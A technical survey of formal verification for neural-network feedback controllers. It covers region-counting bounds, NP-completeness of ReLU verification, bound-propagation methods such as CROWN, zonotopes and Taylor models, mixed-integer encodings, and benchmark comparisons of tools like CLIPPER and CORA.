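In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a *hyperplane*, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the state space: a point on a line, a line in a plane. The question is how many pieces N such boundaries can cut the space into. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use the standard answer for n dimensions, which is at most

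C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of N. The case of the plane shows why. Draw the lines one at a time. The kth line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, which divide it into at most k segments, and each segment cuts one existing region in two. So the kth line adds at most k regions, and N lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + N), which equals the formula for n = 2.

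For a fixed number of dimensions, this bound grows roughly as Nⁿ/n!, far more slowly than 2ᴺ, but it can still be very large. One benchmark in the yearly verification competition is a unicycle model with four state variables, whose controller has one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The bound for this controller is about 2.59 billion regions. If a verifier solved one linear program per region and each took a millisecond, checking a single control step would take about a month.

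Each extra layer can multiply the number of regions. Within each region of the first hidden layer, the inputs to the next layer's neurons are affine in x, so those neurons can divide the region again, up to the same kind of bound. Splitting the unicycle's 500 neurons into two hidden layers of 250 would raise the bound to about 2.6 × 10¹⁶. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general upper bound on the order of Nʰⁿ regions for a network with h hidden layers of at most N neurons each.

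Some deep networks really do grow this way. The function

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying t to its own output gives two such peaks, applying it again gives four, and every further layer doubles the number of affine pieces. Ten layers use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1. A single hidden layer of 20 neurons with the same one input can't have more than 21.

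### Why a small starting set meets fewer regions

The bounds count regions over the whole state space, but a proof about one step needs only the regions that intersect the current set of states. Suppose this set is a box with half-width rᵢ in direction i. Inside the box, the input to a first-layer neuron, w·x + b, differs from its value at the centre by at most |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ. If the value at the centre is larger in magnitude than this sum, the neuron never switches inside the box, so it does not split the box. In the small loop, both neurons are on throughout [1, 2], so one formula covers all those starting states.

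If only 20 of the unicycle's 500 neurons can switch inside the starting box, the bound on the number of regions drops from 2.59 billion to 6,196. How many can switch depends on the weights and the size of the box. A verifier can split a large box into smaller ones, each with fewer switching neurons, but it then has more boxes to check.

The saving is smaller for some kinds of proof. The reachable set can move into parts of the state space where many neurons switch, or spread out until it covers many regions. To prove a set invariant, a verifier must check the whole set, which is usually much larger than a box of starting states.

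### Converting a network into a list

One could avoid the problem by extracting the list from the weights once and then using the exact methods for piecewise-affine controllers. García Soto and Prabhakar (2025), in *A Compositional Algorithm for Computing a Switched System Representation*, do this for ReLU networks of any depth. Their program first converts each layer separately:

1. Start with one region, the whole input space of the layer, and the formula Wx + b.
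2. Take the neurons in turn. Split every region into the part where the neuron's input is positive and the part where it is negative.
3. On the negative part, replace the neuron's row in the formula with zeros.
4. Discard empty parts and go on to the next neuron.

The program then combines the layers. Suppose an earlier layer applies Ax + b on region P, and the next layer applies Cy + d on region Q. Together they apply CAx + Cb + d to the points x in P for which Ax + b lies in Q. These points also form a polyhedron, which the program computes for every pair of regions.

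The program can join the layers in any order, as long as it joins only neighbours. Joining them in pairs, and then joining the pairs, lets several processors work at once. It also means that if retraining changes one of the L layers, the program has to redo only about log₂L joins instead of nearly all of them.

García Soto and Prabhakar tested the conversion on small networks with random weights:

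| Layers | Most neurons in any layer | Upper bound on regions | Regions found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 32 | 8 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 6 | 2,048 | 13 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.05 million | 205 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 8.39 million | 10 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 33.6 million | 6,519 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 7 | 268 million | 12,787 | 138 |

The number of regions is far below the bound in every deep example, but it is hard to predict from the network's size. Two of the five-layer networks have similar dimensions, yet one has 10 regions and the other has 12,787. Computation time generally rises with the number of regions, but not in proportion. The network with 205 regions took two-thirds as long as the one with 6,519. Nearly all of the time is spent joining layers.

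Random weights may also be a poor guide to trained ones. The oscillator network that Vincent and Schwager trained had 248 regions, also a modest number, but that network was small too. None of these networks has close to 500 neurons, so they give little indication of how many regions a trained controller of that size would have.

Another drawback of converting each layer separately is that a low-dimensional plant no longer keeps the number of regions down, because a hidden layer has as many inputs as the previous layer has neurons. For almost any choice of weights, a layer of 20 neurons with 20 inputs has all 2²⁰ activation patterns, or about a million regions, before the program has joined any layers. The program can avoid this by working forward from the plant's state and keeping only the regions that occur, but then it has to convert the layers in order instead of in parallel.

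If the conversion succeeds, the closed loop becomes an ordinary piecewise-affine system. García Soto and Prabhakar illustrate this with a two-state linear plant and a controller with two layers of two neurons each. The controller has eight regions, and in each one the closed-loop matrix shortens every state vector, so the state converges to zero whatever sequence of regions it passes through.

Proving safety over more time steps can be difficult even with tiny networks. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* includes a test with two state variables and a randomly weighted network of four hidden and two output neurons. With the convex-hull shortcut, the method proved the loop safe for five steps. Over ten steps the result was inconclusive, although none of 400 simulated runs entered the unsafe region.

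### Why verification is NP-complete

A cleverer method might avoid the regions altogether. Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any method will be fast on every network.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is *NP-complete* if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists.

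The verification problem for a network without a plant is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies another set of linear constraints. If the output constraints describe unsafe outputs, a "yes" means that the network can violate the specification. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this problem is NP-complete, repairing gaps in an earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues.

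Deciding whether a suitable input exists is in NP because an activation pattern can serve as evidence that is short and easy to check. Once the pattern fixes every neuron as on or off, the network is affine, and a linear program can determine whether there is a suitable input. The earlier proof used the input itself as evidence but did not show that it could be written with a reasonable number of digits, a bound that the linear program provides.

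The proof that the problem is as hard as any in NP starts from 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. The proof turns the formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false:

- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
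- A clause with values a, b and c becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- The network adds up the m clauses. The total is m exactly when every clause holds.
- For each input, an extra output computes ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5. This is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1.

The extra outputs are necessary because a network accepts any real number as input, including values like 0.5 that represent neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues had used a different check, but Sälzer and Lange found that it fails to exclude some values between 0 and 1.

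The verifier then checks whether some input makes the total equal m and every extra output equal zero. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The network is only a constant factor larger than the formula, so a polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

Bollig (2026) explains in *Verification of Neural Networks* that proving safety is coNP-complete, because it means showing that no violating input exists. A violation can be demonstrated with a single input that anyone can run through the network, but no comparably short evidence of safety is known that works for all networks.

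The problem remains hard in the worst case even for simple networks and small input sets. Sälzer and Lange show that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and offsets all come from a set of three values: one negative, one positive and zero. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), proving that a single output stays below a threshold is coNP-hard for one hidden layer over any input set that contains an open region, however small. A small starting box excludes many of a typical network's affine regions, but someone can always construct a network whose complexity lies inside that box.

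### What the hardness result leaves open

Verification is NP-complete, but nobody has proved that it needs exponential time. Froese and colleagues argue that enumerating the regions is essentially the best possible method, but their argument assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time. Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted this conjecture that month with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The argument therefore no longer shows that enumeration is essentially optimal, and a much faster exact method may exist. The NP-completeness proof still holds because it does not use the hypothesis.

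The result also concerns the worst case, and a network built from a logic puzzle is an unusual controller. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that the difficulty of verifying such networks does not depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which training would be unlikely to reproduce. The proof uses some 3-SAT formulas that have a solution and others in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the m clauses. It converts each formula into a network with one hidden layer, so that the largest output differs between the two kinds of formula by at least m/30.

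Random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, then disturbs every weight. The combined effect of the noise also grows with m, but the probability that it closes the gap and changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was always correct, and fast on average over the noise for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most researchers think is impossible. Trained controllers might still be much easier to verify than the networks in this construction.

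A more specific reason for optimism about controllers is that they can have few inputs. The reduction needs one network input per logical variable, so hard formulas need networks with many inputs, while the unicycle controller has only four. Ferlez and Shoukry prove that for one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, a verifier can check all the regions in time polynomial in the number of neurons, but the number of inputs appears in the exponent. Froese and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this if a separate, standard assumption about complexity classes holds. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not settle that assumption.

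Froese and colleagues show that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. The repeated peaks of t(x) give some idea of why one input can be enough, since a deep network can split a short interval into an enormous number of pieces.

This hardness is consistent with the fast exact checks for listed controllers because running time is measured relative to the length of the controller's description. A 3-SAT formula with 100 variables becomes a network with a few hundred neurons plus one per clause. The extra outputs alone switch to a different affine function wherever any of the 100 inputs crosses 0.5, so a list of the same function would need at least 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Checking that list would take time proportional to its length, but no computer could store it.

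Listed controllers can also have this problem. Over T steps, a piecewise-affine loop applies the same map T times, much as a deep network applies one layer after another, so a long run can be hard to check even if a single step is easy.

The most direct way to make verification easier is to reduce the number of neurons that could be either active or inactive. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, since a verifier can check each pattern of active and inactive neurons with one linear program. Practical tools use quick-to-compute bounds to determine the state of as many neurons as they can, then search over the rest with mixed-integer programming or branch-and-bound.

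### Lattice networks

Another option is to choose a form of network whose weights reveal the region boundaries. Ferlez and Shoukry study *two-level lattice* networks, which store N affine functions and combine them in two stages. The network forms M groups of these functions, takes the smallest value in each group, and outputs the largest of the M results:

u = max over groups j of (min over functions i in group j of ℓᵢ(x)).

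A network with several outputs uses one such structure for each. The clipped controller takes this form with the three functions 0.5, −x and −0.5:

u = max(min(0.5, −x), −0.5).

This restriction still allows every continuous piecewise-affine controller, because every such controller can be written as a maximum of minimums of affine functions, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains.

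The advantage is that the output can change formula only where two of the stored functions are equal. In the example, 0.5 equals −x at x = −0.5, and −x equals −0.5 at x = 0.5, while 0.5 and −0.5 are never equal. These two points are the boundaries in the table. In general, N functions have at most N(N − 1)/2 such boundaries per output, and a program can read them all directly from the weights.

Within each region between the boundaries, the ranking of the N functions is fixed. The verifier uses the ranking to find the smallest function in each group and then the largest of those, which is the formula for that region. It then solves a linear program to check the formula against the specification. For a linear plant, the same procedure tests whether a polytope is invariant, except that the linear program checks the next state, Ax + Bu, instead of u.

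For a fixed number of state variables n, the time this takes is polynomial in N and M. The bound grows quickly with N because it contains the factor N²ⁿ⁺³, which is N⁷ for two state variables and N¹¹ for four. With 64 affine functions, there are up to 2,016 tie boundaries, which can divide a plane into about 2 million regions and a four-dimensional space into about 690 billion.

Ferlez and Shoukry's experiments were two-dimensional, with one output and 8 to 64 affine functions. The time to enumerate all the regions grew almost exactly as the number of regions did, as the theory predicts. They also tested invariance on random plants and random networks, but none of the polytopes was invariant. The program could usually stop early at a counterexample, so those times do not measure how long a successful invariance proof would take.

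Verification that takes polynomial time in the size of the network can still be slow if the network has to be very large. The ten-layer function built from t(x) has 1,024 different affine pieces. A deep network computes it with 20 neurons, but a lattice network must store all 1,024 affine functions. Ferlez and Shoukry acknowledge this trade-off and also note that a lattice network needs to store an affine function only once, even if the controller uses it in several separate regions.

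### Networks with no affine pieces

Many neural controllers use smooth functions instead of ReLU. The *sigmoid*, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises gradually from 0 to 1, and *tanh*, the hyperbolic tangent, from −1 to 1. Both are curved throughout, so a network of such neurons has no regions with affine formulas to extract. The image of a polytope generally has curved sides even if the plant is linear, so the verifier must enclose it, as it would for a nonlinear plant.

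Smoothness does not always prevent a simple proof. Replace the clipped controller with u = −0.5 tanh(2x), which also has slope −1 at zero and levels off at ±0.5. The closed loop is then

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5 tanh(2x).

The slope of this function is at least 0.2, because the slope of 0.5 tanh(2x) is at most 1. The next state therefore increases with x, so the endpoints of [−2, 2] determine the interval's whole image. They map to about ±1.9003, so [−2, 2] is still invariant. This proof uses a bound on the slope instead of a list of pieces. With several state variables and hundreds of neurons, such a bound is rarely available, and verifiers usually bound each neuron's output between straight lines.

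The activation function also affects whether a decision procedure is known to exist. For ReLU networks, Bollig describes a procedure that can decide any statement built from networks, linear inequalities, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". If tanh, sigmoid and a logarithmic variant of ReLU are added to this language, the question of whether such a procedure exists is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide all such statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Bollig lists that problem as unresolved.

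This matters less in practice than it may seem. If a smooth network satisfies an output bound with some margin over a bounded set of inputs, splitting the set finely enough and bounding the output on each piece will prove the bound. The computation required depends on how small the margin is and how many pieces the proof needs.

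## How do tools verify a loop that contains a neural network?

Most tools compute simple bounds on the network's output rather than listing its regions. They combine these with bounds on the plant to get a set guaranteed to contain the next state. If that set is too large to determine whether the specification holds, the tool splits the problem into parts and bounds each part again. Tools differ in the shape of their bounds, which matters mainly because it determines how much of the relation between state and action the calculation preserves.

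The small loop is a convenient test. Its plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u, its controller is the two-neuron network u = 0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.5), and the set to prove invariant is [−2, 2]. The loop maps this set exactly onto [−1.9, 1.9], so a good enough method should be able to prove invariance.

### Intervals and lost dependence

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lowest and a highest possible value. On [−2, 2] it goes like this:

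1. x + 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 2.5], so the first neuron outputs something in [0, 2.5].
2. x − 0.5 lies in [−2.5, 1.5], so the second neuron outputs something in [0, 1.5].
3. u lies between 0.5 − 2.5 + 0 = −2 and 0.5 − 0 + 1.5 = 2.
4. 1.2x lies in [−2.4, 2.4], so the next state lies in [−4.4, 4.4].

The verdict is "unknown", and the enclosure is more than twice as wide as the true image. Interval arithmetic lets quantities that depend on the same x vary separately, an error known as *lost dependence*. For u to equal −2, the first neuron must output 2.5, which happens only at x = 2, while the second outputs 0, which happens only at x ≤ 0.5. The value 4.4 also pairs x = 2 with u = 2, an outward push that the controller never makes.

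Analyzing the network perfectly would not fix this, because even with the exact range of u, a plant calculation that treats u as independent of x gives only the inconclusive [−2.9, 2.9] found earlier. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) describes bounding the network's output and then substituting the whole output range into the plant as the simplest approach to closed loops. The alternative is to bound the controller by functions of the state and compose those functions with the plant.

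Splitting the starting set also helps. If we cut [−2, 2] into 40 intervals of width 0.1, plain interval arithmetic proves the loop safe, but only just, because the piece [1.9, 2] maps into [1.68, 2]. With 40 pieces per state variable, though, a plant with six variables would need about 4 billion boxes.

### The wrapping effect

With several state variables, intervals describe a box, and drawing a new box around the states at each step adds a separate error. For example, suppose a plant rotates the state by 45° at every step and the starting states form an upright square centred on the origin. After one step, the true set is the same square turned onto a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates that larger box, so the box around the result is wider still. After eight steps, the true set is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times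 as wide as the original square and has 256 times the area.

This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. It can occur without a neural network or any nonlinearity, even if the tool finds the tightest possible box at every step. A tool can reduce it by using shapes that rotate with the state, or by bounding several steps at once so that it puts the set in a box less often.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation encloses a neuron between two affine functions instead of two numbers. The best-known version is called CROWN, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, builds on it. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and h. If l ≥ 0 the neuron outputs z, and if h ≤ 0 it outputs zero, so in both cases an affine formula is exact. Otherwise the neuron is *unstable*, and the bounds are

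αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the neuron's outputs at l and h.

For the first neuron of the small loop, l = −1.5 and h = 2.5. With α = 1 this gives

x + 0.5 ≤ ReLU(x + 0.5) ≤ 0.625x + 1.25.

For the second, l = −2.5 and h = 1.5. With α = 0,

0 ≤ ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.375x + 0.75.

The first neuron enters u with a minus sign, so its lower bound contributes to the upper bound on u, and the other way round:

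u ≤ 0.5 − (x + 0.5) + (0.375x + 0.75) = −0.625x + 0.75,

u ≥ 0.5 − (0.625x + 1.25) + 0 = −0.625x − 0.75.

Adding 1.2x puts the next state between 0.575x − 0.75 and 0.575x + 0.75. For x in [−2, 2], the next state therefore stays within [−1.9, 1.9], which proves the loop safe without any splitting.

The bounds −0.625x − 0.75 and −0.625x + 0.75 still allow u to be anything from −2 to 2, so they give no tighter a range for u than interval arithmetic does. They help only because their slope of −0.625 captures how u falls as x rises, which cancels part of the 1.2x.

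The proof also depends on the choice of α. If α is left free for the first neuron, the upper bound on the next state is 4.4 − 2.5α, so the proof needs α to be at least 0.96, and α = 0 gives a bound as loose as the one from intervals. A common default picks the lines with the smallest area between them, which here gives α values of 1 and 0. A refinement called α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop adjusting at any point.

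In a deeper network, the calculation works backwards from the output, which is an exact linear combination of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, then substitutes the affine formula of the layer before. It repeats these steps until the bound depends only on the state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that this often gives much tighter bounds than working forwards, because a forward pass must relax each layer without taking the later ones into account, and the errors accumulate.

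The lines depend on l and h, so the program needs a range for every neuron's input before it can start. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a quick interval pass estimates the ranges and backward passes from the hidden layers then tighten them. The first layer needs no tightening, because interval arithmetic is exact for one affine function over a box. Li and colleagues compare the computation needed for one backward pass to that needed for a gradient, which is small enough to repeat the pass for many thousands of boxes.

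### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

A *zonotope* is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor that ranges over [−1, 1]. For example, the set [−2, 2] is the zonotope 2s, with s as its only factor. Applying an affine map to a zonotope gives exactly another zonotope, because only the centre and the vectors need to be mapped. Rotation therefore causes no wrapping. The factors also preserve dependence between variables, so if x and u both contain s, their sum combines the two s terms.

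ReLU neurons are not affine, so the tool encloses each unstable one in a band with parallel edges and adds a new factor for the position within the band. The narrowest band for each neuron doesn't always give the tightest bound on the next state, because wider bands can keep more of the feedback. In the small loop, the narrowest bands have slopes of 0.625 and 0.375, and the controller becomes u = −0.25x ± 0.94. The next state is then 0.95x ± 0.94, which reaches ±2.84, so the proof fails. Slopes of 1 and 0 give wider bands, but the controller becomes u = −x ± 1.5 and the next state is 0.2x ± 1.5, which stays within [−1.9, 1.9].

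*Polynomial zonotopes* also allow powers and products of factors, so they can have curved sides and need not be convex. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, write them as

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · α₂^E₂ᵢ · …) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼHⱼ,

where c is the centre, Gᵢ and Hⱼ are vectors, the exponents E are whole numbers, and every α and β ranges over [−1, 1]. The α factors appear in several coordinates at once and record how these depend on each other. The β factors are independent and usually hold approximation errors.

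This helps with the cubic plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u − 0.02x³, where the earlier proof failed because it treated the cubic term as a disturbance. With x = 2s and the bound u = −x ± 1.5, a polynomial zonotope represents the next state as 0.4s − 0.16s³ ± 1.5. Its largest value is about 1.743, close to the true maximum of 1.74, so the proof succeeds.

Calculus finds that largest value when the polynomial has one variable, but maximising a polynomial in many variables is hard, so tools bound the maximum or split the set. The number of terms also grows at every step, so tools merge some of them into a simpler enclosure to keep the calculation manageable. CORA, a reachability program that uses polynomial zonotopes, makes both compromises.

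### Taylor models

A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. The polynomial's variables describe the starting state and can also include time, so a Taylor model can enclose the plant's motion throughout a control period. Programs such as Flow\* chain these enclosures into a *flowpipe*. *POLAR* (2021) points out that a flowpipe encloses both the later states and their dependence on the starting state. It identifies tracking that dependence over many control steps as the main challenge in these calculations.

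ReLU networks are difficult to handle with Taylor expansions, which need derivatives, because max(0, z) has none at zero. *ReachNN* (2019) approximates the whole network with *Bernstein polynomials*, which need no derivatives, and bounds the approximation error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* uses Taylor models with affine polynomials for the plant and CROWN for the network. It gives CROWN's upper and lower bounds the same slope, so that together they also form a Taylor model.

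Xie and Alanwar show that a smooth network's derivatives are not enough to approximate it well over a large set. A Taylor expansion is accurate near one point and converges only up to the distance of the function's nearest singularity, which may be a complex number. In the smooth version of the small loop, u = −0.5 tanh(2x). The function tanh(2x) has no singularity on the real line but has one at iπ/4, so an expansion around zero diverges beyond |x| = π/4, or about 0.785. On [−2, 2], raising the degree therefore makes the approximation worse, and the tool has to split the set. A steeper tanh has a closer singularity and requires smaller pieces.

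Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev interpolant, which fits the function across the whole interval. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], with polynomials of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure was 30 million times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide. The two methods give identical results if the plant is polynomial, and for sines and exponentials the Chebyshev version can handle sets at most twice as wide as the Taylor version can.

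Several older tools belong to this line of work. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) used the fact that the sigmoid σ satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ) to rewrite a whole network as a system of differential equations, which it gave to Flow\* together with the plant. Sherlock fitted polynomials to the network, and NNV used *star sets*, which resemble zonotopes but place linear constraints on the factors. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods that passed a translated network to external tools often had large over-approximation errors.

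### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer linear program can represent a ReLU neuron exactly. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and h, it uses one binary variable b, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities for the output y:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z;
- y ≤ hb;
- y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

If b = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y = z and the neuron is on. If b = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and the neuron is off. For a linear plant, adding the plant's equations and maximising the next state then gives the exact worst case.

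Letting b take any value between 0 and 1 relaxes the problem to a linear program. The inequalities then describe a triangle whose upper side is the line from the linear bounds and whose lower sides are the lines with α = 0 and α = 1. In the small loop, solving the relaxed problem gives the exact maximum of 1.9. On harder problems, the solver fixes some of the binary variables and solves the relaxed problem again.

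The program needs a copy of the network for each step it covers. The unicycle benchmark's controller has 500 neurons and runs for 50 steps, so a single program for the whole run could need 25,000 binary variables for the controller alone. Ivanov and colleagues replaced each sigmoid in a network with linear pieces and found that the time an MILP solver took to bound the network's output grew exponentially with the number of layers. The solver was still faster than Verisig on small or shallow networks.

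If the plant is nonlinear, its dynamics must also be encoded in the mixed-integer program. OVERTVerify and its successor OvertPoly enclose each nonlinear term between piecewise-affine surfaces and use additional binary variables to select the piece. The network is encoded exactly, but the result for the loop is still an over-approximation.

### Branch-and-bound

*Branch-and-bound* combines quick bounds with splitting. The procedure that Li and colleagues describe first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes a bound over the whole input box, and if that bound is inconclusive, it splits the box in two. It then bounds each part, discards those on which the bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. It ends with a proof when no parts remain, a counterexample if it finds one, or "unknown" if time runs out. A graphics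 processor can bound tens of thousands of parts at once.

The simplest rule splits the longest side of the box. A rule that often works better uses the linear bound a·x + b the program has just computed. It splits the variable xᵢ with the largest product of |aᵢ| and the width of its range, since that variable contributes most to the variation in the bound.

The program can also split on a neuron, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Suppose we want to prove that the controller in the small loop respects its actuator limit, |u| ≤ 0.5, on [−2, 2]. The linear bounds only show |u| ≤ 2, so we split on the second neuron, which switches at x = 0.5:

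- If it is on, x is at least 0.5, both neurons are on, and u is exactly −0.5.
- If it is off, x is at most 0.5. The first neuron's input now lies in [−1.5, 1], its output lies between 0 and 0.4x + 0.8, and u therefore lies in [−0.5, 0.5].

One split completes the proof in this example, where it shortens the interval for x. With several state variables, a split cuts the box along a slanted plane, and a calculation that bounds each neuron separately over the box would not account for the cut. β-CROWN accounts for it by adding a multiple of the split constraint to the bound. In the "off" case, for instance, x − 0.5 is never positive, so adding 0.625(x − 0.5) to the lower bound −0.625x − 0.75 gives another valid lower bound. The x terms cancel, and the lower bound on u rises from −2 to about −1.06 even before the program recomputes the neurons' ranges.

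### CLIPPER: bounding plant and network together

Until recently, branch-and-bound with linear bounds was mainly a method for networks in isolation, because plants contain terms, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, for which the standard library has no joint bound. It can only bound the cosine and the product separately. CLIPPER, the algorithm that Akinwande and colleagues introduced in *Closing the Loop*, treats such a term as one more node in the same calculation:

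1. It lays a grid over the term's inputs and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point, chosen so that the surfaces interpolated between them enclose the term.
2. It picks a slope and lowers a plane with that slope until it lies below every stored lower value. It places another plane above the upper values in the same way.
3. It inserts the two planes beside the neurons' bounds, and runs the usual backward pass through the plant and the network together.

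The planes are valid for any slope, so gradient steps can improve them just as they do α. For the earlier cubic plant, the term −0.02x³ lies within about 0.062 of the line −0.08x on [−2, 2]. Combined with the linear bounds on u, this puts the next state within 0.812 of 0.495x, and so within about [−1.80, 1.80]. This is inside [−2, 2], so the proof succeeds, whereas it failed when the cubic term was treated as a disturbance with no slope.

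CLIPPER first computes *concrete* reachable sets, putting a new box around the states after each step. If these are too loose, it uses *symbolic* reachability, in which the backward pass runs through several steps at once and expresses a late state in terms of the starting state and the disturbances. The program then boxes the states only at the end. It still uses the concrete boxes as the ranges over which it builds its planes.

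Branching can split a neuron or the state at any time step. Splitting a later state tightens the planes at that step directly, while splitting the starting box tightens them only indirectly. On the two benchmarks tested, with the same limit of 96 parts, this produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting box.

Akinwande and colleagues evaluated CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 edition of the yearly verification competition. They replaced each continuous plant with a discrete approximation that advances the state in a straight line over each time step. For the four instances where the specification does not hold, they counted a tool as successful if it computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER succeeded on 10 of the 12 instances, CORA on 8, an interval-based tool called immrax on 7, and OvertPoly and OVERTVerify on 4 each. CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN with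 Taylor models, also succeeded on 4, but it had no discrete-time mode and needed changes to its code.

Proofs are possible only in the other eight instances, and CLIPPER completed six of them. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Instance | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12 | 111 |
| Cart with rotating actuator (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 | 984 |
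| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | unknown | unsupported | unsupported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | unsupported | unsupported |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 | 7.4 | unsupported | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | unknown | unknown | unsupported | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | unknown | unsupported | unsupported |

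No tool in the comparison solved the last two problems. The quadrotor has to bring its altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 from a starting set in which six of its twelve variables each range over [−0.4, 0.4]. The spacecraft has only four state variables, but it must stay within a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target, and its controller has two layers of 256 tanh neurons.

The MILP-based tools could not handle most of the instances because their encoding needs ReLU neurons, and many of these controllers contain sigmoid or tanh functions. The two navigation instances differ only in their controllers. The second controller was trained adversarially, with inputs perturbed to cause errors included in its training. CLIPPER verified it about eight times faster than the first, and CORA about 36 times faster.

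CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and navigation problems, and it had the smallest final set in six of the 12 instances, compared with two for CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason, because CLIPPER reports each reachable set as an upright box, while these vehicles' motion rotates the set as they turn. CORA failed on attitude control and on a 12-variable airplane that CLIPPER could handle. Akinwande's team attributes these failures to CORA's representation, whose computational demands grow with the number of state variables and the size of the network.

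CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these benchmarks. On the unicycle, only 7 of the 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass, and most of the error in the bounds came from the plant. So for small controllers and small starting sets, the vast number of regions a network could have hardly affects verification.

Larger controllers are still difficult. Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system whose controller processes camera images, with a second network standing in for the camera. Earlier work had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe, leaving 2,752 undecided.

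### FABRIC: working from both ends

All the calculations above run forward from the starting states, and their errors grow with the length of the run. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward part by also working backwards from the unsafe set and the goal. FABRIC divides a run of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. Backward steps take more computation, so F was at least three quarters of T in every test.

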